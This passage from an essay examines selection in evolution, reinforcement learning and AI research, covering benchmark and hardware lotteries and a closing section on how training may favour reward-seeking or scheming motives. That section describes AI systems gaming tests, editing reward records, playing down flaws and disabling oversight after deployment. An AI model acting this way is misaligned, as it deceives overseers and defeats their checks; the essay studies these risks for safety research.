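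This strongly selects for the ability to mutate in the right way. A lineage with a 90% chance of completing each cycle has about a 35% chance of surviving ten cycles. Raising the chance per cycle to 99% raises the chance of surviving ten to about 90%. The switch was a short repeated DNA sequence in a regulatory gene. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) calls the work the first experimental evidence of natural selection shaping a genetic system in a way that enhances its future capacity to evolve.

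Such adaptability helps only if future changes resemble past ones. The bacterial switch makes it easy to turn one trait on and off, but gives no obvious help with, say, a new poison. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) studied adaptation to both familiar and new environments, using computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. Some populations evolved so that mutations readily produced useful forms, which sped up adaptation to environments their ancestors had seen. Higher mutation rates sped up adaptation to entirely new ones. The second route is more general but less targeted, since most mutations do not help.

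A training programme can meet the condition without repeating exact situations if the later ones combine familiar parts. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) cites a 2008 study by Parter and colleagues in which circuits evolved under varying environments also worked in new ones. Similarly, the CoinRun agents that trained with coins near the end found coins at the start.

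### Environments that change because the learners do

When agents compete, each side's progress can change the environment for the other, so researchers don't always have to design the changes. In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and the seekers for finding them. At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, which made chasing useless, and the seekers then learned to climb over the walls using ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could use them.

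In a game like this, an agent's current score is a poor guide to its later value. A hider that is good at running away does well against seekers that only chase, but that skill may not help it learn to build a shelter. However, the rules and simulated physics never changed, so the agents could not encounter a kind of object that the simulator lacked.

In some systems, the environment has its own "genome" and changes alongside the agents, while in others a teacher program invents goals for a student. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) describe both kinds in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They argue that optimising for a known objective works well on problems that can be described in advance, but that a search for novelty is needed to produce solutions and objectives that the original problem left out.

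Deployed language models also change the conditions they work in. Lehman and colleagues point out that people respond to them by inventing new uses and new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and that websites written by models become part of the web that later models encounter. Training a model against this year's jailbreaks changes what attackers will try next year.

### Situations that nobody thought of

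In all the cases above, someone could in principle have listed the relevant changes in advance. Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has no good way to deal with kinds of situation nobody could have listed. They draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can express as probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. A caveman could not have estimated when someone would invent the graphics processor, because he had no concept of a computer.

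Most RL research describes the world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities for what each action leads to, and a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Lehman and colleagues object to several assumptions that usually come with this framework:

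- The world in which people use the agent works the same way as the one in which it trained.
- Distant consequences barely matter. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value.
- Each episode starts afresh, so a robot that wears out its motors to finish sooner pays nothing for the damage.

Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but Lehman and colleagues reply that someone usually still has to specify what might vary. In meta-learning, for example, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. The researcher chooses the range of tasks, and the agent's best strategy may be to recognize which familiar task it has been given and apply a known solution. That strategy doesn't require any skill at handling an unfamiliar kind of task.

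Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution, which tries many different ways of living, and those that fail die out, however long that takes. Their example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived in an environment it had not evolved in. But the mussel is an example selected for its success, and to know how robust evolved species are, we would also need to count those that arrived in ballast tanks and died. Evolution's robustness is also mostly that of life as a whole, since individual lineages often fail. Lehman and colleagues mention the trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years and then went extinct. A company can't rely on the same process, because it can't let most of its deployed systems fail so that a few robust ones remain.

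The formal framework can cover more than their criticism suggests. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that can discover states it did not know existed and add them to its calculations, giving each an initial value that assumes nothing about it. The paper proves a limit on the reward the agent loses while learning, and this limit is competitive with those for methods that know all the states from the start. However, the agent still has to learn about a new state after reaching it, so the method helps little if the agent's first mistake there is fatal.

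*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives an agent ranges of probability instead of single values. In one test, the agent chooses between two options, and an unknown and possibly hostile process resets each option's chance of giving a reward at every step. The chance is between 30% and 70% for the first option and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent chooses the second because its chance is always at least 40%, and keeps choosing it even if the first has been doing better. This method handles uncertainty that no one can reduce to a probability, but the designer still has to know the options and supply the ranges.

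Another reply is that systems trained broadly enough become general without any change to the framework. Large language models are trained on text about an enormous range of situations, and they can pick up a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt (in-context learning). Lehman and colleagues agree that broad data and large networks capture a great deal of useful behaviour, and that models may learn something about handling uncertainty from what people have written about it. But they doubt that this is enough, because a model may still reason badly on a kind of problem for which it has seen no good reasoning.

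Frank's article gives theoretical support for the reply. Classical statistics predicted that a system with more adjustable parameters than it needs would memorise its data, but very large networks often generalise better than smaller ones. In some of the theory he reviews, extra parameters spread errors across many directions, so a new environment is less likely to expose a large error in any one of them. This helps with features that varied only a little in training. If a feature never varied, like the position of CoinRun's coin, the data can't show which behaviour is right, however large the network.

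Evidence from puzzles has come to favour the reply more since Lehman and colleagues wrote. They cited ARC, a set of puzzles designed to need skills that training data barely covers, which language models had failed at until recently. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model has since scored 97.5% on the original version. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced interactive puzzles in which the player has to discover the rules. People could solve all of them, but the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for that model in its standard setup.

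These results support both sides. The rise came from broadly trained models, so the way developers train them doesn't rule out solving unfamiliar puzzles. But once the foundation had published the format, developers could train for it, and the scores don't show how much of the gain came from doing so. The best model solved almost nothing on release day, when the score was a better test of how a model handles a kind of problem its developers did not foresee.

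## How does a research community select its methods, and what happens when its questions change?

An idea in machine learning survives only while people work on it, which requires a conference willing to publish the results, a funder, students, and hardware that can run the method at a tolerable cost. The field selects its methods through thousands of separate decisions about papers, grants and computer chips, without a committee choosing them the way a laboratory chooses a checkpoint. Many of these decisions depend on how well a method scores now.

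### How shared tests took over

Before a shared database of faces appeared in the 1990s, researchers rarely reported results for their face-recognition programs on the same images, so they couldn't make informed comparisons between them. Speech recognition and machine translation had solved this problem earlier. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues) traces modern benchmarks to the Common Task Framework, which Fred Jelinek of IBM promoted from the mid-1980s and the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored. It consisted of public training data, a group of competitors, and a referee who scored their programs. With this framework, researchers who had been getting results twice a year could test an idea every hour.

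In machine learning, a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online. Researchers could then rank algorithms by their results on the same test data, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA had the authority and the money to make such comparisons the norm in AI.

Peer reviewers now help enforce the use of standard tests. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) describes reviewers' common complaint that a paper did not use a well-known dataset or did not beat the best score on it. Among papers that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, it found that all those with more than 500 citations reported results on GLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Seven of the eight require comparing two or more pieces of text. That favours transformers, the architecture behind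 most current language models, because they can compare every word in one text with every word in another.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a study by Koch and Peterson, who argue that if researchers can only publish in the best venues by beating the current record, their safest choice is to make small improvements to methods that already work.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues use the term "benchmark lottery" for the luck in which tasks a community adopts. To measure it, they re-ranked models from published results on four popular benchmarks, using only some of the tasks.

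| Benchmark | Models | Effect of changing the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, eight language tasks | Over 55 | Six different winners among the 70 ways of choosing four tasks |
| VTAB, 19 image tasks | 32 | Average correlation of 0.60 between the ranking on one task and the overall ranking |
| Long Range Arena, tasks with long inputs | 11 | The overall winner came first on none of five individual tasks |
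| RL Unplugged, 46 Atari games | 7 | Average correlation of 0.49 between the ranking on one game and the overall ranking |

These are Kendall correlations, which measure how often two rankings put a pair in the same order. A value of 0.60 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs, and 0.49 means about 75%. On VTAB, some tasks correlated negatively with the overall score.

The results show that first place on a benchmark is weak evidence that a method is best. They are less informative about whether the community has chosen the wrong family of methods, since many of the SuperGLUE models were transformer variants whose scores were probably close enough for noise to reorder them.

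Choosing tasks more carefully can remove some of the luck. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of picking a smaller set of tasks that would still rank agents correctly. The rank correlation with the full benchmark fell as low as 0.54 with random tasks, but averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87 with tasks of medium difficulty. However, these correlations only measure agreement with the full benchmark, whose tasks also had to be chosen by someone.

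### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how an idea can also win because it suits the available hardware and software. Its main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the algorithms that deep networks need, including backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error. But the field as a whole took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising.

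Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers. The general-purpose processors of the time handled one instruction after another and fetched their data through a single channel to memory, so training a network with many layers was impractical. Some companies and laboratories built special machines, but most of those that went into use suited the logic programs then popular in AI. The chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for further development.

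The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip developed for video games that performs many simple calculations at once. Researchers began to train networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Software also influenced which methods researchers chose. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that are good for expressing logical rules but awkward for building neural networks.

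Hooker worries that newer chips designed specifically for today's networks will make it harder to try anything else. Capsule networks, which were designed to handle rotated objects in images better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other specialised chips. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that already have paying users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which produces text by gradually removing noise, because current chips are better suited to transformers.

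If a method trains slowly on a chip that doesn't suit it, that doesn't show it would have beaten other methods on a more suitable chip. Hooker accepts this and notes how hard it is to work out what would have happened with different hardware. Research can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

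### Why an early lead grows

Once a method is popular, people write better software for it, find good settings and teach it to students, so the next person has more reason to choose it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a simple model of its consequences, and Puffert, in *path dependence*, gives a numerical example.

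In a simple model, half of the newcomers to a field prefer method A and half prefer method B. Each gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred method or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of the method they choose. Newcomers follow their own preferences while the methods are about equally popular. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, and nobody chooses B again.

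If people arrive in random order, one of the methods takes over after about 440 arrivals on average, and each is equally likely to win. If A gains an early lead of ten by chance, its chance of winning rises to about 74%. Someone who later saw everyone using A might conclude that it was the better method, although the two were equally good.

The community can also settle on the worse method. In another version of the model, everyone has the same payoffs, and B improves faster with use:

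| Earlier users | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever chooses B. After 100 users, the payoffs from A total 1,495, but the total would have been 1,885 if everyone had chosen B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can look ahead, so the owner of B could pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money later. Puffert replies that nobody knows the later payoffs of an unproven technique. The remedy also seems harder to apply in research, because a laboratory that publishes a method can't easily charge everyone who later uses it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, finds that rational guesses about what others will choose can even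 strengthen lock-in.

Some forces in research also push the other way. A popular topic gets crowded, and a newcomer may find it easier to build a reputation with something unusual. In Arthur's model, when a method's returns fall as more people use it, the methods share the market and early accidents stop mattering. Finding out which effect is stronger in machine learning would take evidence from outside the model.

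It is also hard to show that a losing technology was better. The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly kept out the superior Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments in Dvorak's favour were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at no more than 2% to 6%.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly made the same mistake for 70 years. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, and its results improve immediately. Then computation becomes much cheaper, and a general method that uses it outperforms theirs by a large margin.

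In chess, massive search outperformed programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and it beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later did better still with even less built-in knowledge.

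This resembles the earlier example of two training recipes, where the one that lost every small experiment took the lead at about 38 times the computation. If affordable computation doubled every two years, reaching that scale would take more than ten years, so a researcher with a three-year grant would be right to report that the other recipe was better. Sutton recommends favouring methods that keep improving as computation grows, and names search and learning as the two that seem to do so without limit.

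Sutton's account leaves out the failures, so it can't show how often general methods that need a lot of computation succeed. Cheaper computation also helps only the methods that can use the kind that has become cheaper. In 2020, Hooker doubted that researchers could keep making networks larger for long, citing an image network that nearly doubled in size while its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. The large language models of the following six years support Sutton's view more than Hooker's, but they don't show what another approach would have achieved with the same money.

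### Neural networks and support vector machines

In the late 1990s, many researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin. Support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks then in use. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift as an example of selection that was reasonable at the time but ultimately misleading.

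The benchmarks seem to have measured current performance accurately. Neural networks had little data and unsuitable hardware, and a fairer test of the same programs would probably have given the same result. The error was treating current performance as a guide to later value. Measuring how quickly each method improved with more data might have given some warning, but nobody could have run the decisive experiment, which was to train a deep network on a huge collection of photographs.

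Benchmarks can't explain most of the three-decade delay, because the field had suitable hardware for only about the last eight years of it. The earliest work that Hooker cites on neural networks and GPUs is from 2004, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the start of the deep learning era to December 2012, when a network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough result on ImageNet. The yearly ImageNet competition began in 2010, so the field had both the hardware and the competition for only two years before the breakthrough. Benchmarks may still have contributed to the delay, because a larger group of neural network researchers might have adopted GPUs or collected photographs sooner.

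A benchmark also ended the delay in accepting deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and says people changed their minds only after striking results on a test everyone understood. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without such tests.

### Machine translation

Researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the comparison was unequal because an established method comes with years of tuning and software, much of which a new method has to rebuild before anyone can compare the two fairly. They accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation, and claim only that selecting methods by their scores can delay such a change.

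As with image recognition, the early neural methods were probably not ready. Neural translation succeeded once computing power, data and training techniques had improved, and most of those improvements came from outside translation.

The paper also uses machine translation to show why a field needs variety. Work on translation produced the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to the others. Attention became the basis of the transformer, and AlphaFold2 adapted these designs to predict the shapes of proteins, a use that nobody funding translation research in the 1990s could have planned. The protein work was recognised by the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

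Translation was one of the first fields to adopt the Common Task Framework, so the community that produced the attention mechanism had used benchmarks for decades. GPUs stayed on the market because they sold well to people who played games. In both cases, success by one standard supported something that proved valuable by another. These examples support having many separate tests, but they give little reason to exempt ideas from testing altogether.

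### Is AI research narrowing?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used a program that finds topics in text to analyse AI papers from a large preprint archive. It found that the diversity of topics had stagnated in recent years. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones, but had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computation, and worked less on other AI methods, social and ethical questions, and applications such as health.

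Variety in research methods has practical value. Klinger and colleagues mention AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining deep learning with an older technique, tree search. If everyone had abandoned tree search, AlphaGo's developers would have had less to combine. Yet no single company receives the full benefit of maintaining an alternative method, so companies will tend to spend too little on it.

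The study can't show that the field lost anything useful. Stagnation doesn't mean decline, and a community that has found a better method should work on it more. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, methods such as boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines faded quickly around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that suit methods which improve reliably with scale. But these methods would also have faded if deep learning had simply been better, and counting topics can't show which explanation is right. The study was also last updated in January 2022, before the chatbot boom.

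Lotfi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of 41 million research papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI tools increase individual scientists' output but narrow the range of topics that scientists study collectively. The study shows that individuals can do better while the group explores less. It concerns scientists' use of AI rather than how AI researchers choose their methods, so it isn't evidence that benchmarks cause a similar narrowing.

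### Saturated tests and private attempts

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied sixty language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the paper concludes that saturation is now the norm. The usual response is to create a harder benchmark.

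On a test with 500 questions, an improvement that raises a model's odds of a correct answer by half lifts its score from 50% to 60%, and the test will rank the original and improved models wrongly less than once in a thousand tries. If the model starts at 98%, the same improvement raises its score to only 98.7%, and the test will rank them wrongly about one time in five. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores are high. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study that found wrong labels on 6% of ImageNet's validation images, and correcting such errors changed the ranking of models with similar scores.

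Models may reach a benchmark's ceiling because they can do the task or because they trained on the questions. The final scores look the same either way, so saturation alone doesn't show that the benchmark failed. Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one of the same kind makes it possible to rank models again, but if the old benchmark measured the wrong thing, the new one may too.

Leaderboards add a problem of unequal access to private testing. According to Lotfi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues found that undisclosed private testing had affected rankings, to the benefit of a handful of companies. If a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best result, the winner's curse raises its score by about 1.5 standard errors on average, an advantage that a competitor submitting one version doesn't get.

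This distorts the ranking of current models and may lead researchers to copy the wrong company's methods. But it can't show that the field has dropped a promising approach, especially if all the companies on the leaderboard use similar methods.

### The case for benchmarks

The statistician David Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and open competition, which he calls frictionless reproducibility, speed up research because anyone can reproduce a result and build on it immediately. Commenting on this argument, Benjamin Recht compares machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm, in which researchers pursue goals they can approach in small steps and ignore the rest. On this description, benchmarks work well for problems like the earlier smooth puzzles, but poorly when researchers need to find a way around a dead end.

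Doing without an agreed benchmark is also risky, because researchers can then choose tests that favor their own method. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery" and warn of it in recommender systems and parts of reinforcement learning, where researchers have more freedom to choose their tests.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks. He argues that benchmarks have still worked because a model's ranking on one dataset often carries over to another, even though its score rarely does. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, generally did better on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking held on many other datasets.

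The most demanding check used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Rankings held up well in ImageNot, where the pictures changed but networks still had to sort them into categories. They differed between tasks in VTAB, where networks also had to count objects and judge distances. The evidence suggests that rankings hold up better when the data changes than when the task does.

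ImageNot was the same size as ImageNet, so it doesn't test what happens when the amount of data and computation changes, as it did when support vector machines lost their lead.

Hardt also thinks that language models have weakened the case for benchmarks. They train on so much of the internet that nobody knows which models have already seen data that prepares them for a particular test, although giving them all the same training beforehand can correct for this. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into a single ranking, which he compares to an election. Adding a few weak models to some popular benchmarks can change the order of the leading models, much as a minor candidate can change who wins.

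### The exaptation tax

Exaptation happens in research too, when an idea proves valuable for a purpose its inventors didn't have in mind. This can happen only if the idea survives until that use is found. Lotfi and colleagues say that selection on benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax" by making work less likely to survive if its value is indirect or depends on future problems.

Selecting methods by benchmark score can leave a field without the ones it needs later, for three reasons. Competing on benchmarks takes computing power and engineering skill, so people without them leave the field or never enter it, and the field loses their unusual combinations of ideas. The researchers who remain have reason to work on whatever can raise a score. And no test can measure how useful a method will be for problems that nobody has described yet.

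Backpropagation is the paper's best example. Seppo Linnainmaa described its mathematical core in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks, so no AI benchmark could have led researchers to it. Paul Werbos applied similar techniques to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis while trying to model political forecasting, and others popularised the method for machine learning more than a decade later.

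The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another tries to spot the fakes, is a less convincing example. It did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. But the conference accepted it, so reviewers could evidently recognise a good idea that had not beaten the best score.

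### When the question changes

According to the paper, AI researchers have for most of the field's history asked whether machines can behave intelligently, and they increasingly ask whether machines can do so while remaining aligned with human values, interpretable and safe. The first question often has an answer that doesn't depend on who is judging. For example, a photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, and fixed rules determine who wins a game of Go. There is no single accepted definition of alignment, interpretability or safety, so people have to decide together what counts as success.

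Measuring fairness shows the difficulty. Suppose a program flags people as likely to default on a loan. In each of two groups, it catches 80% of future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags do default. In the first group, 500 people in 1,000 will default, so the program flags 400 of them and 100 of the 500 who would repay, or 20%. In the second group, 200 in 1,000 will default, so it flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 who would repay, or 5%. The program is equally accurate for both groups by the first two measures, but it wrongly flags people who would repay at four times the rate in the first group, and better data won't determine which measure should count.

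Lotfi and colleagues argue that scores on capability benchmarks have been shown over decades to correlate with real progress, but that nobody has shown the same for alignment and safety benchmarks. If researchers choose methods by an unproven measure, they will progress towards whichever definition happened to catch on first.

This contrast is too sharp in places. Raji and colleagues argue that even GLUE and ImageNet don't measure the general language understanding or vision that people claim for them, so the first question has had unvalidated measures too. Some safety questions also have plain answers, such as whether an agent deleted a file it had been told to keep. Still, it seems that safety depends more on judgements about which behaviour is acceptable, and that researchers have had less time to check their measures of it against what happens in use.

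### Proposals and objections

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but reduce their influence on which research survives. They first propose judging papers by several standards separately. If one paper scores 9 for novelty and 4 for benchmark results, and another scores 7 for both, the second has the higher average. If papers were ranked separately on each standard, the first could be accepted as the most novel. They would also add some randomness when choosing among papers of nearly equal quality, and treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of a new idea.

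Their second proposal is to create venues, funding and career rewards for exploratory work, including work that disproves a basic assumption without offering a replacement. The third is to make the study of benchmarks a core research activity and to train researchers to question the rules by which they judge each other. They consider this urgent because governments are starting to write benchmarks into regulation, where mistakes will be harder to correct.

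They answer five objections. The first is that benchmarks have produced enormous progress. They reply that benchmarks selected among ideas that earlier exploration had supplied, and that neural networks survived two periods of collapsed funding because a few people persisted. This is a fair account of where the ideas came from, but the survival of neural networks also shows that a field can keep an unfashionable idea alive without the protections they propose, though perhaps only by luck.

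The second objection is that nobody can observe a discovery that never happened, so no evidence could refute the claim of a tax. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't identify particular losses. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential, and add that researchers can observe narrowing.

Abandoning an idea is usually less permanent than losing a species, because the idea often remains in print and someone can revive it. Hooker describes how engineers rediscovered the main ideas behind Charles Babbage's computer about a century after he had them. The delay was long, and some practical knowledge may have died with the people who had it. But protecting an idea takes salaries and computing time that could support other work. Studying fewer topics is therefore an expected loss only if the neglected topics were worth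 more than what replaced them, and the data on narrowing don't show that they were.

We can't list the lost ideas, but researchers could estimate how often such losses happen by testing a random sample of abandoned methods with modern data and hardware. A random sample would avoid the selection bias in the paper's examples, nearly all of which eventually succeeded. If hardly any of the old methods proved useful, the tax would look small. Until someone does this, the tax is plausible but its size is unknown.

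The third objection is that protected venues could shelter poor work. The reply is that protected work would still have to be excellent by some standard, and that support would be temporary, with the results checked afterwards. The time limit is hard to reconcile with the paper's own examples, because neural translation took about 17 years to become competitive and backpropagation took longer.

The fourth objection is that wealthy industrial laboratories already do exploratory research. Lotfi and colleagues reply that those laboratories will choose questions that matter to them. Safety research benefits everyone, so companies competing for an advantage may do too little of it. Klinger and colleagues found that company research covers fewer topics, which gives this reply some support.

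The last objection is that safety needs more rigorous measurement, and that moving away from benchmarks would weaken it. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the field needs such measures, and object only to using them to decide which research survives before anyone has checked that they track what people want. This distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain in practice, because a developer with two models and one safety test has to release something and will probably release the model that scores higher.

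## What does selection on measured behaviour imply for alignment?

A developer who releases the model with the higher safety score is choosing it for how it behaved during the test, but alignment also depends on why it behaved that way. A model that follows instructions because it aims to help and one that follows them because it aims to score well could behave identically in every test, then differently once they are no longer being scored. The CoinRun agents seemed to be going for the coin until researchers moved it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who study how to measure reward-seeking in language models, mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

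### How a motive gains influence

*The behavioral selection model*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to work out which motives training favours. It treats a motive as a part of the model's computation that makes the model more likely to take actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. This way of describing motives is for predicting behaviour and doesn't assume that the network has a separate component for each one. A motive's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it, and in how many situations. In principle, researchers could measure this influence by disabling the motive and calculating the KL divergence between the model's choices with and without it.

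The central claim is that a motive gains influence by causing the actions that training selects. Applying it means working out what each motive would make the model do during training, and then how those actions affect the motive's chance of shaping behaviour in deployment, when people use the model for real work.

A motive can gain influence this way even if its goal isn't reward. If an agent wants praise from its developers, and the same work earns both praise and reward, training will strengthen that motive. But this happens only if what the agent does to satisfy the motive also earns reward. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the file where developers record its rewards. Training strengthens this motive if the agent can raise the number only by writing better code. If the agent can edit the file, it may do that instead, which wouldn't strengthen the motive because training uses the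 real reward rather than the number in the file.

### Different motives with the same score

Suppose a laboratory trains a coding agent on 100 tasks, five of which have faulty tests that reject correct code. An agent with the intended motive, to write the code the user asked for, passes 95. A reward-seeking agent writes whatever the tests accept and passes all 100. An agent with a long-term aim, such as gathering resources for a project years away, also passes all 100, because a high score makes it more likely to be deployed, where it can pursue that aim. Redwood Research calls the last kind a schemer.

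In a simple model, each motive starts with some share of the influence. Each round of training multiplies each motive's share by its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The starting shares are invented.

| Motive | Tasks passed | Share at the start | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 95 | 90% | 41% | 5% |
| Reward-seeking | 100 | 8% | 47% | 76% |
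| Long-term aim | 100 | 2% | 12% | 19% |

The intended motive loses share only because of the faulty tests. With one faulty test instead of five, it would still have 77% after 100 rounds, and with none it would keep its 90%. But the reward-seeking motive keeps four times the share of the long-term aim because the two always score the same, and neither longer training nor more tasks of this kind would change this ratio.

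An agent with several narrower motives could also pass all 100 tasks. It might care about passing tests when it writes code and about pleasing the user when it chats, without any general interest in reward. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic researchers found a model roughly like this, which cared about exploiting its reward in coding but behaved well in conversation.

The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why differences in motivation matter. An agent with a long-term aim might cooperate throughout training and then disable oversight in deployment, when more is at stake. A competent reward-seeker might find new ways to get what it wants as its abilities grow. A collection of narrow motives, tuned to the training tasks, is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

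### What decides between equal scores

The starting shares in the table represent prior plausibility, meaning how likely each motive is apart from the effect of selection on behaviour. Pretraining is one influence on this, since a model that has learned to imitate people and has read its developers' descriptions of how it should behave may start with something close to the intended motive, and may keep it. Redwood Research thinks many current models finish RL without using tricks that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried those tricks during training and so were never rewarded for them.

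Other considerations favour different motives. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to represent than dozens of special rules, which favours reward-seeking and long-term aims over a collection of narrow motives. Long-term aims are also favoured if training picks more or less at random among motives that fit, because there are many possible long-term aims and all of them would lead to good scores. But an agent with a long-term aim has to work out each time that scoring well will serve that aim, and it may lose the aim through disuse if it spends all of training chasing reward. A reward-seeker can skip that reasoning step, and an agent with narrow habits can skip even more reasoning.

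Nobody knows how much weight each consideration deserves. The argument from counting is especially weak, because the count depends on how finely we divide the possible aims, and training doesn't pick from a list. We can therefore use the behavioural selection model to identify which motives a training process would favour over the intended one, but not to predict which of those the AI will end up with.

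Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning, and that the same is true of several similar goals. For example, an AI might want each of its actions reinforced, or want its developers to deploy it regardless of reward. Redwood Research calls AIs with any of these goals, including reward-seeking, fitness-seekers.

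### Testing before release

Developers test a model before they release it, which adds another round of selection. They could, for example, credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward would accept and so reveal that it does, while a model with a long-term aim would have reason to refuse, since accepting might lead the developers to retrain it.

Suppose the final shares in the table came instead from many separate training runs, so that 76% of runs produced a reward-seeker, 19% a model with a long-term aim, and 5% a model with the intended motive. If this test catches 90% of the reward-seekers, 10% of the models with long-term aims, and none with the intended motive, nearly 60% of the models that pass will have long-term aims. The test still helps, because it raises the share of models with the intended motive from 5% to 17%. But it removes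 the misaligned models that were easiest to notice, and a developer who sees fewer failures might conclude that the remaining models are safer than they are.

Fitness-seekers are in some ways easier to manage than schemers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that they often take little to satisfy, that developers will probably notice their misbehaviour at first, and that one copy of a reward-seeker would readily report another for a reward. It cites signs of fitness-seeking in current models, which sometimes write the expected answers to a test into their code, train on test questions, or play down problems with their work.

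The near-term danger is that a fitness-seeker works well only where someone might check. In AI capabilities research, a developer can run an experiment and see whether the score rises. It is much harder to check whether a safety plan will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. A laboratory that delegated both kinds of research to a fitness-seeker could get real progress on capabilities but safety work that only looked good.

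### Objections to the model

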